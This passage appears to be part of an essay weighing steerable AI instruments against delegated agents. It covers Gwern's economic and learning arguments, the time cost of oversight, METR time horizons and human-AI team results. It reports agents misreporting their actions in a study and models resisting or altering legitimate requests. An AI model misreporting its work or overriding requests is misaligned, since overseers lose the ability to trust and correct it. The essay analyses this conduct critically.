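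Achieving both is especially difficult with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Hoscilowicz suggests that if such models become extremely capable and remain easy to steer, people misusing them on a large scale could be more dangerous than AI that nobody can control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and update its safeguards, but the company, rather than the user, then has the final say over what the instrument will do.

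The distinction is useful against attackers, but authorised users can have bad aims too. The manager is entitled to use her layout program and can type "last few seats" without bypassing anything. A guarantee about form could stop the program from reproducing a known ticket design, but not from printing the false claim, because the same words would be true on a busier night. A delegated agent that can see the bookings might recognise the lie and refuse to print it. But its refusal depends on training, and an agent with that much discretion may also resist or alter a legitimate request, as the models did with the letters.

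Defenders of instruments can reply that responsibility at least stays traceable. If the manager typed the words, the poster's edit history can show it, and she can't blame the software. But if she asked an agent for a poster that sells tickets, she and the agent's developer can each blame the other. Keeping responsibility traceable was Shneiderman's central concern in 1997. It also fits the ordinary idea of responsibility that Byrnes describes, in which people trace an event back to whoever's will ultimately caused it. Someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank, for example, bears much of the blame.

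The reply is convincing for choices the user made herself, but less so for choices she only approved. If she clicked "yes" 500 times, the log is evidence that she gave permission, but not that she understood what she was permitting. Holding her solely responsible would excuse designers who rely on a kind of review that people often fail at. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that an operator has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the result resembles a human team in which nobody knows who is responsible for what.

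Traceability also does little to deter anonymous users or people who don't fear punishment, and it can't undo harm. Delegated agents can be traceable too, since software can record everything they do. The agent's own account isn't enough, because 10.3% of the failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* involved agents misreporting their actions. One experienced user in that study had stopped trusting the agent's summaries and routinely checked the changed files before accepting them.

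## What fine-grained control costs in capability

Every form of control takes time, including checking each file an agent has changed. A user who steers in detail waits longer than one who accepts whatever the agent delivers, and may get worse results if the agent is better at the job than she is. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that these disadvantages will lead people to replace tools with agents almost everywhere, because agents are worth more economically and end up more intelligent. Gwern's tools only advise and leave all action to people, so they aren't quite steerable instruments, but both take up a person's time.

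### The hours a user adds

The economic argument relies on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of decisions.

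The same arithmetic works for slower jobs. Suppose a job takes a person 27 hours. An agent can do it in 1 hour, but the user spends 3 hours steering the agent and checking the result. The job now takes 4 hours, so the gain is

$$\frac{27}{1 + 3} = 6.75$$

An agent ten times as fast would raise the gain only to about 8.7. The gain cannot exceed $27/3 = 9$, however fast the agent becomes. Without steering, the agent would be 27 times as fast as the person even at its current speed.

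The limit is the length of the job divided by the hours of steering. If agents take on 270-hour jobs and steering grows in proportion, the limit stays at 9. If the user still needs only 3 hours, because she makes a few important choices and leaves the rest to the agent, it rises to 90. Requiring her input on every command therefore keeps the limit from rising as jobs get longer, while requiring it on only a handful of choices does not.

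The example assumes an unusually fast agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast as a person would need 5.4 hours for this job, and 3 hours of steering would reduce the speedup from 5-fold to 3.2-fold.

It also assumes that the unsupervised agent gets the job right. Suppose each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, so the agent needs two attempts on average. If software can check whether an attempt worked, the job takes 2 hours on average and the gain is 13.5-fold. If the user has to spend 3 hours checking each attempt, the job takes 8 hours and the gain is 3.4-fold, half of what she would get by steering one attempt to success. Whether delegation is faster can therefore depend on how long it takes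 to recognise a failure.

Gwern is right that the pressure to remove people is strong where speed earns money. Removing them is risky, as Gwern's own example of Knight Capital shows. The trading firm's losses mounted before anyone could work out the problem and step in. In many other jobs, the user isn't the bottleneck. If a theatre's posters take two days to print, three hours of steering lengthen the whole process by about 6%.

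### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's second argument is that a system that can choose what to look at, which examples to learn from and how long to think will do better than one that can't, even at tasks that only require an answer.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing doses at random would take roughly 1,000 tests. If she instead tests the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on, she needs about ten. For a precision of $\varepsilon$, the number of tests grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rather than $1/\varepsilon$. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form from *active learning*, where a program selects which examples to have labelled.

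Choosing also helps at other levels. *Attention* lets a network concentrate its computation on the relevant parts of its input, and *adaptive computation* lets it work longer on hard problems. Other programs search for better network designs. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then played against itself and tried positions the records didn't contain. Self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength.

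A system that learns only from what people normally do may also have large gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of those mistakes. A tool trained on those records may respond badly as soon as something unusual happens. Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. It can also take far more computing power than learning from records.

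The argument is right about how to build capable systems, but most of the choices it describes aren't consequential for the user. A theatre manager loses no control when an image model chooses which part of her sketch to attend to. A developer can also train a system by letting it act, then give it to users as an instrument. AlphaGo, for example, practised on a simulated board, but a player could use the finished program just to suggest moves. The conflict between control and capability is sharper when a system has to learn from the real world while it works. An agent that finds the best ticket price by experimenting on customers makes consequential choices to learn.

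The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise. In his view, few methods turn computing power into intelligence as well as training a model to predict fixed data. He described GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as an "intelligence forklift" that had taken 99.9% of the computing power, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. He accepted that people would build agents and didn't argue that a person must always approve their actions.

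Barak's description fitted the models of that time well. It fits current ones less well because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which for some models probably now uses almost as much computing power as prediction training. The share of computing power was always an imperfect measure, because a final stage of training that uses little of it can greatly change what a model is good for. Even if nearly all of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, its developer can still connect it to an email account. Barak's reply shows that a tool can be very intelligent, but not that people will prefer to use it as a tool.

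### A proof that agents include tools

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it works like a tool. When acting doesn't help, it matches the tool, and when acting does help, it can do better. If $T$ is the set of everything a tool can do, $A$ is the larger set of everything an agent can do, and $V$ is the value of a result, then

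$$\max_{a \in A} V(a) \ge \max_{a \in T} V(a)$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best that each system could do, and a user gets whatever the agent picks. Suppose the manager reliably gets an advisory tool's best result, a sales plan worth £250. An agent could carry out a plan worth £300, but one time in ten it emails subscribers the wrong date, which costs her £1,000. On average she gets $0.9 \times 300 - 0.1 \times 1000 = £170$ from the agent, even though it could have recommended the tool's plan and stopped there. In the terms of Vafa and colleagues, the agent has the smaller producibility gap and the larger steerability gap.

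Gwern states that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. The proof also requires the agent to maximise the user's $V$ rather than some other score, and ensuring that is the hard part of alignment. The proof doesn't cover verification either. An agent's best plan might be better than the tool's but take the manager a week to check.

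The same reasoning would also show that controls never reduce capability. Users can leave the controls alone, so a system's best possible result must be at least as good with them as without them. But in practice people do use the controls, sometimes badly, as when participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* edited good plans and made them worse. Having more options guarantees a result at least as good only if the person or agent choosing among them chooses well.

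### How long a task an agent can finish

These arguments matter more as agents become able to do larger jobs alone. METR measures this ability with a *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs.

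In March 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An unsupervised agent can therefore sometimes do a job that would take a person more than three working days and that few people would have delegated to an AI a year earlier.

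The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same applied to the newer tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

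A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that a second attempt will fix a failure. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and always failed on the rest. Rerunning those failed tasks is unlikely to help, so the 13.5-fold gain from automatic checking is too optimistic for many jobs, and steering might be the only way to finish them.

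METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

Figures from OpenAI's own research show a similar difference. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes, the company estimated how often its agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in:

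| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

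Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do on real work. For an 80% success rate, he finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is inexact because it converts one measure of capability into another, and because some tasks that researchers delegated may have been impossible. But only a very large error could explain a factor of 33, so a 27-hour benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what a user can safely delegate without supervision.

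Models' judgement seems to lag furthest behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to show. So Gwern's point about learning from action is best supported in the fields that need the least human judgement.

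The current division of research work between people and agents may not last. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents that do well-defined research tasks while people set priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to deploy a system. By November, OpenAI's researchers said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the company had examined, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version. The Rundown AI reported that one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

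### Mathematics with and without a guide

Mathematics is the best current example of delegation with very little steering. In February 2026 OpenAI's models attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the answers. People guided the models by hand, and The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls the effort a "chaotic sprint". OpenAI (2026) thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It had also believed a sixth, for problem 2, until outside mathematicians' analysis changed its mind.

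By August the company needed to give much less guidance. A newer model found arguments for ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model translated each one into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

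On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. No mathematician could have closely steered that many attempts. If each had taken 3 hours to steer, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

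OpenAI published nothing on more than nine in ten of the problems, but that failure rate is tolerable in mathematics because a wrong proof does little harm and a computer can often catch it. Checking the proofs still took work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes, and revised 14 others. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

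The OpenAI release doesn't show that guidance is unnecessary in general. OpenAI could keep whichever of its 4,000 problems the model succeeded on, but a researcher who needs one particular result can't switch to another problem. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted a "big mathematics" in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. In the OpenAI release, the model seems to have done much of the creative work too, though people still chose the problems.

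### When people and AI do worse together

Steering can reduce quality as well as speed. Gwern's example is *advanced chess*, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People still contributed, mostly by preparing the opening moves.

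*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

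Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the user would get 70 right by herself. She overrules it 20 times, which corrects six of its ten mistakes but spoils 14 correct answers. Together they score 82, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would. She would improve on the AI's score only if more than half of her changes were right.

The results also depended on the task. Combinations of people and AI tended to lose on decisions, such as classifying images, and did significantly better on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the measurements came from those. In most of the experiments, a person received a recommendation and then made the final decision, so the results are better evidence about advice than about fine-grained controls. The AI systems tested are also now very old.

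Two trials from 2025 fit this pattern. The simulated user who improved Magentic-UI's results had a solution plan that the agent lacked, while the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had no such advantage.

Neither trial used a late-2026 agent on long work that participants had chosen themselves, so the trials can't show how much steering hurts or helps there. They suggest that a person improves the result mainly when she has information the agent lacks. As agents get better, that information will increasingly be about what she wants rather than how to do the job.

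### Where steering is worth the time

A rough calculation shows when steering pays for itself. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent makes a serious mistake, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $c$ the chance that the user catches it. If steering takes $s$ hours and an hour of her time is worth $w$, it is worth doing when

$$c\,p\,L > w\,s$$

Suppose the manager values her time at £20 an hour, the agent has a 10% chance of getting a date wrong, and she would catch 90% of such mistakes. Three hours of steering cost £60, so they are worth it only if the mistake would cost more than about £670. Avoiding an £80 reprint of flyers doesn't justify the steering, but avoiding sending the wrong date to every subscriber might, since she can't recall the emails. If she only checks the date, which takes five minutes, the threshold drops below £20. A narrow check before an irreversible action often takes so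 little time that the loss of speed hardly matters.

Steering also sacrifices little capability when the user can recognise a good result much more easily than she can describe one. A manager who can't say what makes a poster elegant can pick the best of eight drafts in a minute. METR's staff could tell that the AI-designed tests weren't useful, although nobody had a formula for a useful test. This advantage disappears if recognising a good result takes as long as producing it, as it might with a complicated database.

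In matters of taste, the agent can't simply be better than the user the way a chess program can, because her preferences are part of what makes the result good. It may learn to predict them, so she needs to steer less. But she may not know what she prefers until she sees it, and predictions based on her old choices could keep giving her more of the same. Even a poster isn't only a matter of taste, since the agent might know better than she does what makes people buy tickets.

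Some activities are worth doing for their own sake. A guitarist doesn't want software to finish her practice in a tenth of the time. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automating an activity would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it automated, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, expected savings and other factors. Concern about privacy was not independently associated with wanting less automation. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional work.

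Respondents who were open to some automation asked the AI to help or work alongside them in 66.2% of answers, and to do the task or produce the result itself in 48.0%. Many asked for both. They explicitly kept review or the final say for the person in only 8.8% of answers. The share who want this is probably higher, because the question didn't ask about oversight and people may have taken it for granted.

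These answers were about imagined agents and came from people who had all used AI before. Those who had used it for a particular task wanted more of that task automated, either because the experience persuaded them or because they already liked the idea. Preferences at work seem less one-sided. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI and, on nearly half of the tasks, wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. An expert's estimate of what a task requires doesn't include what the worker gets out of doing it, though some of the extra involvement may be a waste of time.
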